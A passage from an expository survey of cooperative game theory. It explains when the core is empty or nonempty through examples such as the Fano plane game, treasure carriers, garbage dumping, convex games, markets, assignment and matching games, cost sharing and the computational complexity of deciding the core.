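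The shortfall is larger in larger planes. A projective plane with 13 points has four points on each line and four lines through each point, so the same method gives a balanced sum of 13/4. Richardson (1956) examines such games in *On finite projective games*, and Maturo and Maturo (2014), in *Finite geometric spaces, Steiner systems and cooperative games*, also treat affine planes and other finite geometries. *Block design games* studies families of coalitions in which every two coalitions share a player.

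For any coalition in the Fano game, either that coalition or the players outside it win. For coalitions of three and four players, this follows from counting the four-player coalitions that contain a line. Adding one of the four remaining players to each of the seven lines gives 28 coalitions, all different because two lines together cover five points. The other seven four-player coalitions are the complements of the lines. So if a three-player coalition is not a line, the four players outside it win.

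Game theorists call a simple game with this property strong. *A class of simple games* (1958) reports that a strong simple game has at least as many minimal winning coalitions as players who matter to some coalition. The two numbers are equal only in the seven-player projective game and in one infinite family. The three-player majority game has three of each and the aunt's game has four of each, so both must belong to that family.

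In all these strong games v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N) for every coalition S. Osborne and Rubinstein call such a game zero-sum and set an exercise to show that its core is empty unless the game is additive, meaning that merging separate coalitions never changes their total worth. To prove this, let x be a core vector. Then x(S) ≥ v(S) and x(N∖S) ≥ v(N∖S). The left sides sum to v(N), and so do the right sides, so both inequalities are equalities. Hence v(S) = x(S) for every S, and the game is additive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built much of their theory on zero-sum games, where cooperation matters only if the core is empty. This may be one reason they did not treat the core as a solution.

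### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game the worth of a coalition depends only on its size, so v(S) = f(s) for every coalition S with s members. The Bondareva–Shapley condition then reduces to comparing coalitions' average worth per member.

**Theorem.** A symmetric game has a nonempty core if and only if f(s)/s ≤ f(n)/n for every size s.

If the condition holds and every player receives f(n)/n, a coalition of size s receives s·f(n)/n in total. This is at least f(s), so the equal split is in the core.

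Suppose instead that f(s)/s > f(n)/n for some s. Seat the players around a table and take the n coalitions of s consecutive players. Each player belongs to exactly s of them, so weights of 1/s balance the collection. The weighted sum of the coalitions' values is n·f(s)/s, which exceeds f(n), so the core is empty.

The proof could also use all coalitions of size s with equal weights, which give the same balanced sum, but the table uses far fewer. With twenty players and s = 10, it uses 20 of the 184,756 coalitions of that size.

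If a symmetric game has any core vector, the equal split is one. In a game with n players, where a coalition of s players is worth f(s), the smallest total that can give every coalition at least its worth is the largest of the numbers n·f(s)/s for s from 1 to n. The core is therefore nonempty exactly when no point on the graph of f lies above the straight line from the origin to (n, f(n)).

Under majority rule with an odd number n of players, the smallest winning coalition has (n + 1)/2 members, so the smallest sufficient total is 2n/(n + 1). This is 3/2 for three players, 7/4 for seven and about 1.98 for 101, and it is always below 2. The sufficient total is larger for the Fano game than for majority rule among seven players because the smallest winning coalitions in the Fano game have three players rather than four.

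Raising the quota short of unanimity reduces the shortfall but does not remove it. Aumann's lectures include a game in which any eight of ten players win. Satisfying every coalition would take 10/8 = 1.25 units, but only 1 is available. If a vote requires k of the n players, a winning coalition of size k averages 1/k per player, which is at most 1/n only when k = n. The core of such a vote is therefore nonempty only under unanimity, when every player has a veto.

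### Players who can earn only in pairs

In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, which they credit to Shapley, n people have found treasure in the mountains, and each piece takes two people to carry. Shapley took the idea from the 1948 film *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*. A coalition of s people is worth s/2 if s is even and (s − 1)/2 if s is odd. The worth per person is therefore ½ when s is even and less than ½ when s is odd.

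If n is even, the grand coalition has the highest average, and paying everyone ½ is in the core. For n ≥ 4 this is the only core vector. However the players are divided into pairs, the pairs earn n/2 in total, which is all the grand coalition has to distribute, so each pair must receive exactly 1. Any two players can be paired, so any two payments add up to 1, and with more than two players this forces every payment to be ½.

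If n is odd and at least 3, the core is empty because f(2)/2 = ½ exceeds f(n)/n. With five people, for example, the pairs 12, 23, 34, 45 and 15 form a balanced collection when each has weight ½. Their weighted sum is 5/2, so the five people would need at least 5/2 pieces to satisfy every pair, but the grand coalition carries only 2.

The conflict arises because one person has no partner. Suppose two pairs each split a piece equally and the fifth person gets nothing. The fifth can offer one of the four 0.6 of a piece and keep 0.4, which leaves that person's old partner alone. The old partner can then make a similar offer to someone else.

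The shortfall is half a piece for any expedition with an odd number of people, from three upward. With 101 people, the grand coalition carries 50 pieces and would need 50.5 for the core to be nonempty. The core is empty even though the shortfall is only 1 percent, because the theorem requires the full amount. This kind of shortfall can arise only if the possible partnerships contain a closed ring with an odd number of players, so it never arises in markets where every partnership joins a buyer to a seller.

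### The garbage game

Worths can also be negative, as in a game from Shapley and Shubik (1969), *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*. Each of n players has one bag of garbage and must leave it in somebody's yard. A player loses 1 for each bag left in their yard.

The members of a coalition S that does not include everyone can put all their bags in outsiders' yards. In the worst case, the n − s outsiders put all their bags in the coalition's yards. The grand coalition has no outsiders and must keep its own n bags. This gives

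v(S) = −(n − s) for s < n, and v(N) = −n.

The average for the grand coalition is −1 and the average for a coalition of n − 1 players is −1/(n − 1). With two players the averages are equal, and the core is the single point (−1, −1). With three or more players the smaller coalition has the better average, so the core is empty. For three players the violated inequality is

½v(12) + ½v(13) + ½v(23) = −3/2 > −3 = v(N).

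Any n − 1 players can put their n − 1 bags in the remaining player's yard and receive only one bag in return. An allocation prevents this only if each player loses at least n − 1, so that the others together lose at most 1. With three players, each would have to lose at least 2, for a total of 6, but there are only three bags.

The game is superadditive, and it is zero-sum in Osborne and Rubinstein's sense because −(n − s) − s = −n. Cooperation among everyone destroys no value, but it leaves no outsiders onto whom a smaller group could shift its losses.

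These worths depend on an assumption about what outsiders do. Shapley and Shubik let players dump their garbage on anyone, and Nakayama compares their model with one in which a coalition can pay to keep outsiders' garbage out. Nakayama illustrates this with the wards of Tokyo, and notes that it is unrealistic to assume that distant players can form a coalition as easily as neighbours.

A harmful side effect does not by itself make the core empty. Osborne and Rubinstein take a second game from Shapley and Shubik, in which n factories draw water from a lake and discharge waste into it. A factory can treat its waste at a cost of b. Every factory must also purify the water it draws, at a cost of c for each factory that does not treat its waste. The game assumes that c ≤ b ≤ nc and, as in the garbage game, that those outside a coalition harm it as much as they can, which here means treating none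 of their waste.

When one member of a coalition of size s treats its waste, the coalition pays b and saves c for each of its s members. The coalition therefore treats all of its waste or none of it, and its cost per member is the smaller of nc and b + (n − s)c. For example, with five factories, c = 1 and b = 3, the costs per member are:

| Coalition size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
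| Cost per member | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For all permitted values of b and c, the grand coalition has the lowest cost per member. By the theorem on symmetric games, the core is therefore nonempty and contains the vector in which every factory bears a cost of b. Each factory that joins the treatment agreement makes the lake cleaner for the others, whereas in the garbage game the last player to join leaves the coalition with nowhere outside itself to dump garbage.

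### A game that breaks exactly one inequality

The games so far are highly symmetric or have worths of only 0 and 1, and simple tests expose them. In the following four-player game the violation is much harder to find. The worths are

- v(12) = v(13) = v(14) = 60
- v(234) = 60
- v(123) = v(124) = v(134) = 60
- v(N) = 95
- 0 for the single players and for the pairs 23, 24 and 34.

The game is superadditive. For example, player 1 and the coalition 234 earn a total of 60 separately and 95 together. The coalitions that earn at least 60 are the winning coalitions of the aunt's game, but here the grand coalition earns more than its parts earn in total when separate.

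The four-player list has 42 minimal balanced collections. Their balanced sums in this game are:

| Collections | Weights | Number of collections | Balanced sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {12, 13, 14, 234} | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ⅔ | 1 | 100 |
| {12, 13, 234, 4} and similar | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 3 | 90 |
| {12, 134, 234} and similar | ½, ½, ½ | 3 | 90 |
| {123, 124, 134, 234} | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 80 |
| {1234} | 1 | 1 | 95 |
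| all others | various | 33 | at most 60 |

Only one inequality fails, the one with 100 on the left and 95 on the right, but that is enough to make the core empty. Checking every partition, every coalition of three and the other collections with overlapping members would not find the failure. *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games* (Kroupa and Studený, 2018) uses the same collection as its example of a minimal balanced collection that is not a partition.

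To see the conflict without weights, let a be the payment to player 1. Players 2, 3 and 4 must each receive at least 60 − a, because each of them can earn 60 with player 1. The total is then at least a + 3(60 − a) = 180 − 2a, which is at most 95 only if a is at least 42.5. But players 2, 3 and 4 can earn 60 together without player 1, which leaves at most 35 for a. No payment to player 1 satisfies both bounds, so the core is empty.

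If v(N) were 100, both limits would equal 40 and the core would be the single point (40, 20, 20, 20). When v(N) is at least 90 but less than 100, only the inequality for {12, 13, 14, 234} fails. Below 90, the inequalities for the six collections with a sum of 90 also fail, and below 80 an eighth inequality fails. At v(N) = 60 the game is the aunt's game with every worth multiplied by 60, so the aunt's game violates eight inequalities.

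An exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein uses the same collection. The coalitions 12, 13, 14 and 234 are worth ¾, the grand coalition is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0, so the balanced sum is 5/4. This game is not superadditive, since 12 is worth ¾ but 123 is worth 0. Three further balancedness inequalities also fail, those for {12, 13, 234, 4}, {12, 14, 234, 3} and {13, 14, 234, 2}, each with a sum of 9/8.

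### What the last players to join add

These failures have a common cause, which can be seen in what players add by joining last. A coalition T adds v(N) − v(N∖T) when it joins all the other players. In the core, T can receive at most this amount, because the others must receive at least v(N∖T). For single players, these limits are the ceilings from the contractors' game.

Now take any balanced collection of coalitions T, with weights μ_T, and a core vector x. Then

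v(N) = Σ μ_T x(T) ≤ Σ μ_T [v(N) − v(N∖T)].

Therefore, if the core is nonempty, the weighted sum of what the coalitions in any balanced collection add by joining last is at least v(N). A coalition S adds v(N) − v(N \ S) by joining last. This condition is equivalent to balancedness, because replacing coalitions by their complements and rescaling the weights turns one inequality into the other. The games in the table fail the condition because the sum is less than v(N) for some balanced collection.

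| Game | Coalitions that join last | Balanced sum of what they add | v(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, v(N) = 85 | 1, 2, 3 | 45 + 25 + 5 = 75 | 85 |
| Three-player majority | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fano plane | the seven single players | 0 | 1 |
| Five treasure carriers | the five single players | 0 | 2 |
| Garbage, three players | 1, 2, 3 | −2 − 2 − 2 = −6 | −3 |
| Four players, v(N) = 95 | 1, 23, 24, 34, with weights 1, ½, ½, ½ | 35 + 52.5 = 87.5 | 95 |

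In the majority, Fano and treasure games, removing any one player leaves the total worth unchanged. A core allocation therefore cannot give any player a positive payoff, yet there is a positive amount to distribute. In the garbage game, the last player to join lowers the total worth from −1 to −3.

The four-player game passes the test for single players, since each adds 35 by joining last and 4 × 35 = 140 is more than 95. It still fails the condition because any two of players 2, 3 and 4 also add only 35 by joining last. For example, players 3 and 4 raise the worth from 60 to 95 when they join players 1 and 2, so they can receive at most 35 together in the core. The same limit applies to players 2 and 3 and to players 2 and 4. Adding the three limits counts each player twice, so players 2, 3 and 4 can receive at most 52.5 in total, but they can earn 60 by themselves.

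Overlapping coalitions can have high worths even when players add little by joining the grand coalition last, because superadditivity constrains only disjoint coalitions. The pairs 12, 13 and 14 are each worth 60, but they all contain player 1, so superadditivity does not require the grand coalition to be worth their sum of 180.

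## Games that always satisfy the condition

Convex games always have a nonempty core. In these games, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller coalition within it. An empty core often comes from the opposite pattern, in which players add a lot to small coalitions but little when they join last. Two kinds of game from economics, markets in divisible goods and production problems that a linear program can solve, also have nonempty cores.

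### Convex games

A game is convex if every two coalitions S and T satisfy

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

When S and T have no member in common, v(S ∩ T) is 0 and the inequality is superadditivity. Convexity also constrains coalitions that overlap. An equivalent condition is that what a player adds never falls as the coalition grows. If S is part of T and player i is not in T, then

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

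In a convex game, a player i outside T adds at least as much to T as to any subset S of T. This is the convexity inequality for S ∪ {i} and T, whose union is T ∪ {i} and whose intersection is S. Conversely, suppose that contributions never fall as coalitions grow. Then the players in S but not in T, joining one at a time, add at least as much to T as to S ∩ T, which is the convexity inequality for S and T.

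In the contractors' game, the strictest convexity inequality is v(12) + v(13) ≤ v(N) + v(1). The game is therefore convex when v(N) is at least 140, although its core is nonempty when v(N) is at least 90.

If the players arrive one at a time and each receives the value they add to the coalition already present, the resulting payoffs form a marginal vector. There is one such vector for each order of arrival.

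**Theorem.** In a convex game, every marginal vector is in the core.

To prove this, number the players in order of arrival and let player i receive v({1, …, i}) − v({1, …, i − 1}). These payments add up to v(N) because every other term cancels. When a member of any coalition S arrives, the players already present include all the earlier members of S and perhaps some outsiders. By convexity, the member adds at least as much to this group as to the earlier members of S alone. The payments to the members of S therefore add up to at least v(S).

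For the contractors with v(N) = 150, the marginal vectors are:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 80 | 0 | 70 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 110 | 0 | 40 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 110 | 40 | 0 |

The core is the hexagon with these six corners. When v(N) = 100, the game is not convex, and the order 1, 2, 3 gives (0, 80, 20). Players 1 and 3 receive 20 in total but could earn 60 as a pair.

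In 1971 Shapley published the theorem that every marginal vector of a convex game is in the core, and in 1981 Ichiishi proved the converse, that only convex games have this property, as *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026) recounts. To prove the converse, take coalitions S and T, and let the members of S ∩ T arrive first, then the rest of T, then the rest of S, then everyone else. The marginal vector x gives v(S ∩ T) to S ∩ T, v(T) to T and v(S ∪ T) to S ∪ T. Hence x(S) = v(S ∪ T) − v(T) + v(S ∩ T). If x is in the core, this is at least v(S), which is the convexity inequality.

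The Shapley value is the average of all the marginal vectors, so in a convex game it is in the core. For the contractors with v(N) = 150 it is (60, 50, 40). Shapley also showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) that the core of a convex game is its only stable set.

Convex games also occur outside economics. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* treats the compression of data from several sources as a convex game. Suppose two sensors each record a stream of bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and their readings agree 89 percent of the time. A computer that sees both streams can compress each pair of readings to about 1.5 bits, since the second reading adds only about 0.5 bits to the first. David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved that even if the sensors cannot communicate and each compresses its own stream, a common receiver can recover both streams if each sensor sends at least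 0.5 bits per reading and together they send at least 1.5 bits per pair of readings.

These are the inequalities of a cooperative game in which a coalition's worth is the amount of information in its data that is not in the other sensors' data. The game is convex for any number of sensors, so its core is nonempty. This means that separate compression needs no more bits in total than joint compression. For the two sensors, the core is the line segment from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1).

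A weaker form of convexity may not guarantee a nonempty core. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* finds that the core can be empty under one such form, although a simple condition determines when it is.

### The glove game

A game can have a nonempty core without being convex. Suppose player 1 owns a left-hand glove, players 2 and 3 each own a right-hand glove, and a pair of gloves sells for 1. Then v(12) = v(13) = v(N) = 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. These are the same worths as in the market with one buyer and two sellers, so the core is the single point (1, 0, 0).

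The game is not convex, because v(12) + v(13) = 2 while v(N) + v(1) = 1. Player 2 adds 1 by joining player 1 but nothing by joining players 1 and 3. In four of the six orders of arrival, player 1 arrives after another player and receives 1. In the other two, player 1 arrives first and the next player receives 1, which gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), neither of which is in the core. The Shapley value, (⅔, ⅙, ⅙), is not in the core either, since players 1 and 2 together receive ⅚ but could earn 1.

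Right-hand owners also receive nothing in the core when there are 101 of them and 100 left-hand owners. Each right-hand owner adds nothing by joining last, so the left-hand owners receive 1 each. If one right-hand owner leaves, the core contains every division that gives each left-hand owner the same amount a, between 0 and 1, and each right-hand owner 1 − a.

### Markets

The glove game is an example of a market game. In a market, each trader i starts with a bundle aᵢ of divisible goods and has a utility function uᵢ, which gives the value in money of any bundle to that trader. The traders can also pass money to one another. The worth of a coalition is the largest total utility its members can reach by redistributing their own goods:

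v(S) = max Σ uᵢ(xᵢ), where both the bundles xᵢ and the initial bundles aᵢ have the same total over S.

The utility functions must be continuous and concave. Concave means that a trader's utility for the average of several bundles is at least the average of the trader's utilities for the individual bundles.

**Theorem.** Every market game has a nonempty core.

Shapley and Shubik prove this by showing that the game is balanced. Take a balanced collection with balancing weights λ_S.

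1. For each coalition S in the collection, choose an allocation that achieves v(S), and let yᵢ(S) be the bundle it gives to member i.
2. Give each trader i the bundle zᵢ = Σ λ_S yᵢ(S), where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain i. Their weights add up to 1, so zᵢ is an average.
3. The bundles zᵢ use exactly the goods available. Each coalition S contributes λ_S times its members' initial goods, so trader i's initial goods appear with total weight 1.
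4. By concavity, uᵢ(zᵢ) is at least Σ λ_S uᵢ(yᵢ(S)). Adding over all traders gives v(N) ≥ Σ uᵢ(zᵢ) ≥ Σ λ_S v(S).

Unlike the contractors' overlapping pairs, this plan does not need a timetable, because traders average goods instead of time.

The last step requires concavity. Suppose three traders each own one unit of a good. Each trader's utility is 0 up to one unit, rises steadily to 1 at two units, and stays at 1 after that. Two traders can earn 1 by giving both units to one of them. Three traders can also earn only 1, since the third unit adds nothing. This is the three-player majority game, and its core is empty. If each pair gives its two units to a different trader, every trader gets two units in one pair and none in the other. Each trader's average is one unit, which is worth 0, but their average utility is ½. If utility instead rose steadily from 0 at no units to 1 at two, three traders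 would earn 3/2 and the core would contain (½, ½, ½).

Shapley and Shubik give a second proof that finds a core vector. When the goods are allocated so that total utility is v(N), there are prices at which each trader's bundle maximizes utility minus cost. Each trader's payoff is the utility of that bundle, minus its cost, plus the value of the trader's initial goods. If a coalition redistributes its own goods, the total cost of its members' new bundles equals the value of their initial goods, so their total utility cannot exceed their total payoff. In the glove game, a left-hand glove has price 1 and a right-hand glove has price 0, which gives (1, 0, 0).

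### Totally balanced games

If some traders leave a market, the others still form a market, so every subgame of a market game has a nonempty core. A game with this property is called totally balanced.

**Theorem.** A game is a market game if and only if it is totally balanced.

For the converse, Shapley and Shubik build a market from the game.

1. Each player starts with one unit of a personal good, such as their own time.
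2. All players have the same utility function u. The value of a bundle is the most money it can earn when the players' time is divided among coalitions, which earn in proportion to the time they use.
3. This function is concave. Doubling a bundle doubles its value, and two bundles together are worth at least the sum of their values, because the plans for both can run side by side.
4. Dividing a coalition's goods among its members therefore never yields more than giving them all to one member. The worth of a coalition R in the market is the most that its members can earn by dividing one unit of time each among the coalitions inside R. This is the largest balanced sum for R, and in a totally balanced game it equals v(R).

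A balanced game need not be totally balanced. In an example by Shapley and Shubik, players 1, 2 and 3 play the majority game, in which any two of them earn 1. All four players together earn 2, but player 4 adds nothing to any smaller coalition. The core contains (½, ½, ½, ½), which gives every pair 1 and every three players 1.5. If player 4 leaves, the remaining players can earn only 1, and the core of their subgame is empty. The game is therefore not totally balanced, so no market produces it.

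Every subgame of a convex game is convex, so convex games are totally balanced and are therefore market games. The glove game is totally balanced but not convex.

Shapley and Shubik asked whether games without stable sets, such as the one Lucas had just discovered, could arise in an economy. They used his example to construct a market that has ten traders, ten goods besides money, and no stable set. They also proved that every game with a nonempty core has the same stable sets as some market.

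### Linear production games

Linear programming gives a direct way to find the prices in some markets. Owen's *On the core of linear production games* (1975) studies players who pool resources to make products that sell at fixed prices. A coalition's worth is the most it can earn from its members' resources.

For example, suppose a table takes 3 units of wood and 1 of labour and sells for 90, while a chair takes 1 unit of wood and 2 of labour and sells for 80. Player 1 owns 30 units of wood, player 2 owns 10 of each resource, and player 3 owns 20 units of labour. Together they have 40 units of wood and 30 of labour. Their best plan is to make 10 tables and 10 chairs, which earns 1,700.

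The dual program sets a price p for wood and a price q for labour. It minimises the value of the whole stock, 40p + 30q, subject to the condition that no product sells for more than the resources it takes:

- table: 3p + q ≥ 90
- chair: p + 2q ≥ 80.

The solution is p = 20 and q = 30, and the stock is worth 800 + 900 = 1,700. Paying each player the value of their resources gives (600, 500, 600).

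This method always produces a core vector. No product sells for more than the resources used to make it are worth, so no coalition can earn more than the value of its own resources, which is what its members receive. By the duality theorem, the total value of all players' resources equals v(N). Any group of players can use the same technology, so every subgame also has a nonempty core.

The core can contain other vectors. In the example, player 2 can earn 500 alone, and players 1 and 3 can earn 1,200 together. These amounts add up to the 1,700 that all three players earn together, so player 2 must receive exactly 500 and players 1 and 3 exactly 1,200 between them. Players 1 and 2 can earn 900, and players 2 and 3 can earn 800, so the core is the segment from (400, 500, 800) to (900, 500, 300). Now suppose there are two copies of each player. Two players of type 1 and one of type 3 can make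 20 tables and earn 1,800. One player of type 1 and two of type 3 can make 4 tables and 18 chairs and also earn 1,800. With these coalitions, the only payments still in the core are 600, 500 and 600 for players of types 1, 2 and 3.

According to *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear Programming Games*, the core always converges to the payments from dual prices as the number of copies grows. The paper also determines when a finite number of copies is enough.

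### Assignment games

Linear production games allow a plan to include half a table. In other problems, fractions have no meaning. An assignment game, which Shapley and Shubik introduced in an article published in the early 1970s, has two groups of players, such as buyers and sellers, and each player can have at most one partner from the other group. Vazirani uses the example of a tennis club that enters mixed-doubles teams in a tournament. Suppose the club has two women, A and B, and two men, C and D, and the teams would earn the following amounts:

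| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 3 |

The best choice is the teams AD and BC, which earn 14. The teams AC and BD would earn 13.

The linear program for this choice gives each possible team a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers for the teams that include any one player add up to at most 1. Its dual chooses nonnegative payments to the players with the smallest total such that the two members of each possible team together receive at least what the team would earn. Any solution of the dual gives every coalition at least what it can earn on its own, because a coalition earns money only through teams of its own members. The payments add up to the optimal value of the linear program. The club has only v(N), the most that whole teams can earn, so the payments would exceed v(N) if fractional teams could earn more.

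In an assignment game, fractional teams cannot earn more than whole ones. Suppose a best plan contains fractions, and we follow the fractional teams from player to player. The route either returns to a player it has already visited or ends at a player with time to spare. Every closed route has an even number of teams, because it alternates between women and men. We can raise the fractions of every other team on the route by a small amount and lower the rest by the same amount without exceeding any player's limit. Either this change or its opposite does not reduce the earnings, so we can continue in that direction until some fraction becomes 0 or 1. Repeating this removes all the fractions.

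The core of every assignment game is therefore nonempty, and it consists of the optimal solutions of the dual. In the tennis example, A and D must receive 8 together, and B and C must receive 6 together. The core vector that is best for both women gives 8 to A, 4 to B, 2 to C and 0 to D. The one that is best for both men gives 4 to A, 0 to B, 6 to C and 4 to D. Shapley and Shubik proved that every assignment game has two such extreme vectors, which coincide if the core is a single point.

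Vazirani uses complementary slackness to show that a player receives money in some core vector exactly when every best choice of teams includes that player. This explains why right-hand owners receive nothing in the glove game, where each of them can be left out of a best choice. Vazirani also finds that some core vector gives two potential partners more in total than their team would earn exactly when no best choice includes that team. In the tennis example, team AC would earn 10, more than any other team, but does not play. The core vector (5, 0, 6, 3) pays A and C a total of 11 because both are valuable to their actual partners.

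### Matching games and odd cycles

In a matching game, any two players joined by an edge of a graph can form a partnership. A coalition's worth is the most its members can earn by forming separate pairs.

Suppose five players form a ring and each pair of neighbours can earn 1. As with the five treasure carriers, the players can form at most two separate pairs, which earn 2 in total. Giving each of the five neighbouring pairs weight ½ yields 5/2, so the core is empty. The method for removing fractions fails because the weights cannot alternately rise and fall around a ring with an odd number of edges.

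*The Complexity of Matching Games* (2022), by Benedek, Biró and colleagues, describes a general test: the core of a matching game is nonempty if and only if the best matching earns as much as the best half-matching, in which each edge has weight 0, ½ or 1. The best half-matching can be found using a new graph that has two copies of every player, i′ and i″. Each edge ij becomes two edges, i′j″ and i″j′, each worth half as much as ij. Every edge in the new graph joins a ′ copy to a ″ copy, and the best matching there earns the same as the best half-matching in the original graph. For the ring of five, the new graph is a ring of ten edges worth ½ each, and its best matching uses five of them and earns 5/2.

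The core can be nonempty even when there is an odd cycle. Suppose three players can earn v(12) = 2, v(13) = 1 and v(23) = 1. The pair 12 earns 2, and the three pairs weighted by ½ each also earn a total of 2, so the core is nonempty and contains (1, 1, 0). If v(12) falls to 1.9, the weighted total is 1.95, which is more than the pair 12 earns, so the core is empty. *New Characterizations of Core Imputations of Matching and b-Matching Games* (2022) gives a larger example in which a small reduction in one edge's weight empties the core.

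A matching game can be balanced without being totally balanced. In a six-player example from Benedek and colleagues, the best matching and the best half-matching both have value 7. Without player 6, the best matching has value 5 and the best half-matching has value 5½, so the core of the remaining game is empty. If every edge has the same weight, a matching game is totally balanced exactly when its graph has no odd cycle. The players on a shortest odd cycle can form pairs only along the cycle, so their subgame has an empty core for the same reason as the ring of five.

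### Why whole-number solutions matter

Xiaotie Deng, Toshihide Ibaraki and Hiroshi Nagamochi extended this test to a much larger class of games. In these games, each activity j needs a particular group of players Gⱼ and earns wⱼ ≥ 0, and each player can take part in at most one activity. The worth of a coalition is the most it can earn from activities that use only its members. In a matching game, every group Gⱼ is a pair.

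**Theorem.** Such a game has a nonempty core if and only if the linear program that allows fractional activities has an optimal solution in whole numbers. The core is then the set of optimal solutions of the dual program.

Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi applied this criterion to problems such as network flows, connectivity and graph colouring in *Optimization Games on Graphs* and *Algorithmic Aspects of the Core of Combinatorial Optimization Games*.

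1. Payments satisfy every coalition exactly when none is negative and each group Gⱼ receives at least wⱼ. The condition is necessary because each group can carry out its activity alone. It is sufficient because a coalition's best plan uses separate groups, each of which already receives at least what it earns.
2. The least total that satisfies every coalition is therefore the optimal value of a program with one constraint per activity. This program is the dual of the one that allows fractional activities, so the two have the same optimal value.
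3. The core is nonempty exactly when this least total equals v(N), the most that whole activities can earn. The two are equal exactly when some whole-number plan is optimal among the fractional ones.

If each player spends any unused time alone, a fractional plan is a set of balancing weights, and a whole-number plan is a partition of the players. In any superadditive game, v(N) is at least the total worth of every partition, so by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem the core is nonempty exactly when no fractional plan is worth more than the best whole-number plan. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* derives the theorem from a version of this criterion.

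The same paper extends the criterion to activities whose earnings do not add up, provided that activities never earn more together than separately. A whole-number solution is then no longer enough. Suppose two players each have an activity that earns 1 by itself, but running both earns nothing. The linear program does not account for this conflict, and its whole-number solution runs both activities for a total of 2. But v(N) is 1 and each player can earn 1 alone, so the core is empty. The correct test is to compare the value of the linear program with v(N).

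Vazirani argues that integrality explains why duality worked so well for the assignment game. Unlike the linear program behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the one for the assignment game has variables only for possible teams. Its corner points are whole matchings, so it gives both the worth of the game and the core. They are whole because the program's matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Each corner point solves a square system of equations with whole-number constants, so by Cramer's rule each of its entries is a whole number divided by a determinant of 1 or −1, and is therefore whole.

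Total unimodularity is not necessary. Vazirani (2022), in *Cores of Games via Total Dual Integrality*, uses a more general condition, under which the dual has a whole-number solution whenever the weights are whole numbers. One application is a game in which some pairs of agents quarrel and no team may contain such a pair. If each agent has a positive worth alone, two quarrelling agents are worth less together than apart, so the usual core is empty. Vazirani therefore pays groups of agents who all quarrel with one another instead of individuals. This extends the duality method but changes the definition of the core.

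### Cost games

In many applications, the players share a cost instead of a profit. Let c(S) be the cost of serving coalition S. A division of the total cost is in the core if no coalition pays more than its own cost:

x(N) = c(N), and x(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S.

The Bondareva–Shapley condition is also reversed. The core is nonempty if and only if

Σ λ_S c(S) ≥ c(N) for every balanced collection and its balancing weights.

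This follows from the original theorem with v(S) = −c(S), because changing the signs reverses the inequalities. The counterpart of convexity is that a player adds less to the cost of a larger coalition, or

c(S) + c(T) ≥ c(S ∪ T) + c(S ∩ T).

For example, suppose three towns want to connect to a power plant. A direct line from the plant costs 4 to town 1, 6 to town 2 and 7 to town 3. A line between towns 1 and 2 costs 3, one between towns 2 and 3 costs 2, and one between towns 1 and 3 costs 5. The cheapest network runs from the plant to town 1, then to town 2 and then to town 3, and costs 9. If each town pays for the line that leads from it towards the plant, the payments are (4, 3, 2).

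This rule always gives a core vector. Suppose a coalition S builds its own cheapest network, and every other town builds the line it pays for under the rule. Every town is then connected to the plant, so the cost is at least c(N):

c(S) + x(N∖S) ≥ c(N).

Since x(N∖S) = c(N) − x(S), we have x(S) ≤ c(S). Vazirani credits Granot and Huberman with proving that these games always have a nonempty core.

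### How hard it is to decide

For a game given as a list of all its worths, linear programming can decide whether the core is nonempty in time polynomial in the length of the list. For a game with a much shorter description, such as a graph or a set of rules, the time is measured against the length of that description.

Deng and Papadimitriou studied games in which each pair of players has a weight, which may be negative, and a coalition is worth the sum of the weights of its pairs. Only 190 weights are needed to describe a game with twenty players. The core is nonempty exactly when, for every coalition S, the total weight of the pairs joining S to the other players is not negative. If each player receives half the total weight of their pairs, S receives v(S) plus half of this joining weight, so the payments are in the core when the condition holds. If the joining weight is negative for some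 S, then v(S) + v(N∖S) exceeds v(N) and the core is empty.

The core is therefore nonempty exactly when there is no way to split the players into two groups with a negative total weight between the groups. This always holds if no weight is negative. If weights of both signs occur, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible splits, and Deng and Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that deciding whether the core is nonempty is co-NP-complete. If the core is empty, a split with negative total weight proves it, and a computer can check that proof in polynomial time. But no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide whether the core is empty unless P = NP.

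Greco, Malizia and colleagues showed in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) that much richer descriptions do not make the problem harder in this sense. One such description is a marginal contribution net, a list of rules such as "add 5 if players a and b are both present" or "add 3 if a is present and b is not". Any game can be written this way. Ieong and Shoham had asked whether there is still a short proof that a core is empty, since the certificate that the Bondareva–Shapley theorem seemed to offer was exponentially long. Greco and colleagues showed that there is, because the proof needs at most n coalitions. Their result covers these nets and any other description from which a computer can calculate each coalition's worth in polynomial time. Ieong and Shoham had already found a polynomial-time method for nets whose rules connect the players in a nearly tree-like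 way.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, studied superadditive games that list the worths of only some coalitions and derive the rest from superadditivity. Checking whether a given payoff vector is in the core is easy, because only the listed coalitions matter. Deciding whether the core is nonempty is NP-complete, and the difficulty is closely related to the need for whole-number solutions. A linear program quickly finds the smallest total payoff that satisfies every listed coalition, but finding v(N) requires finding the best partition of the players into listed coalitions.

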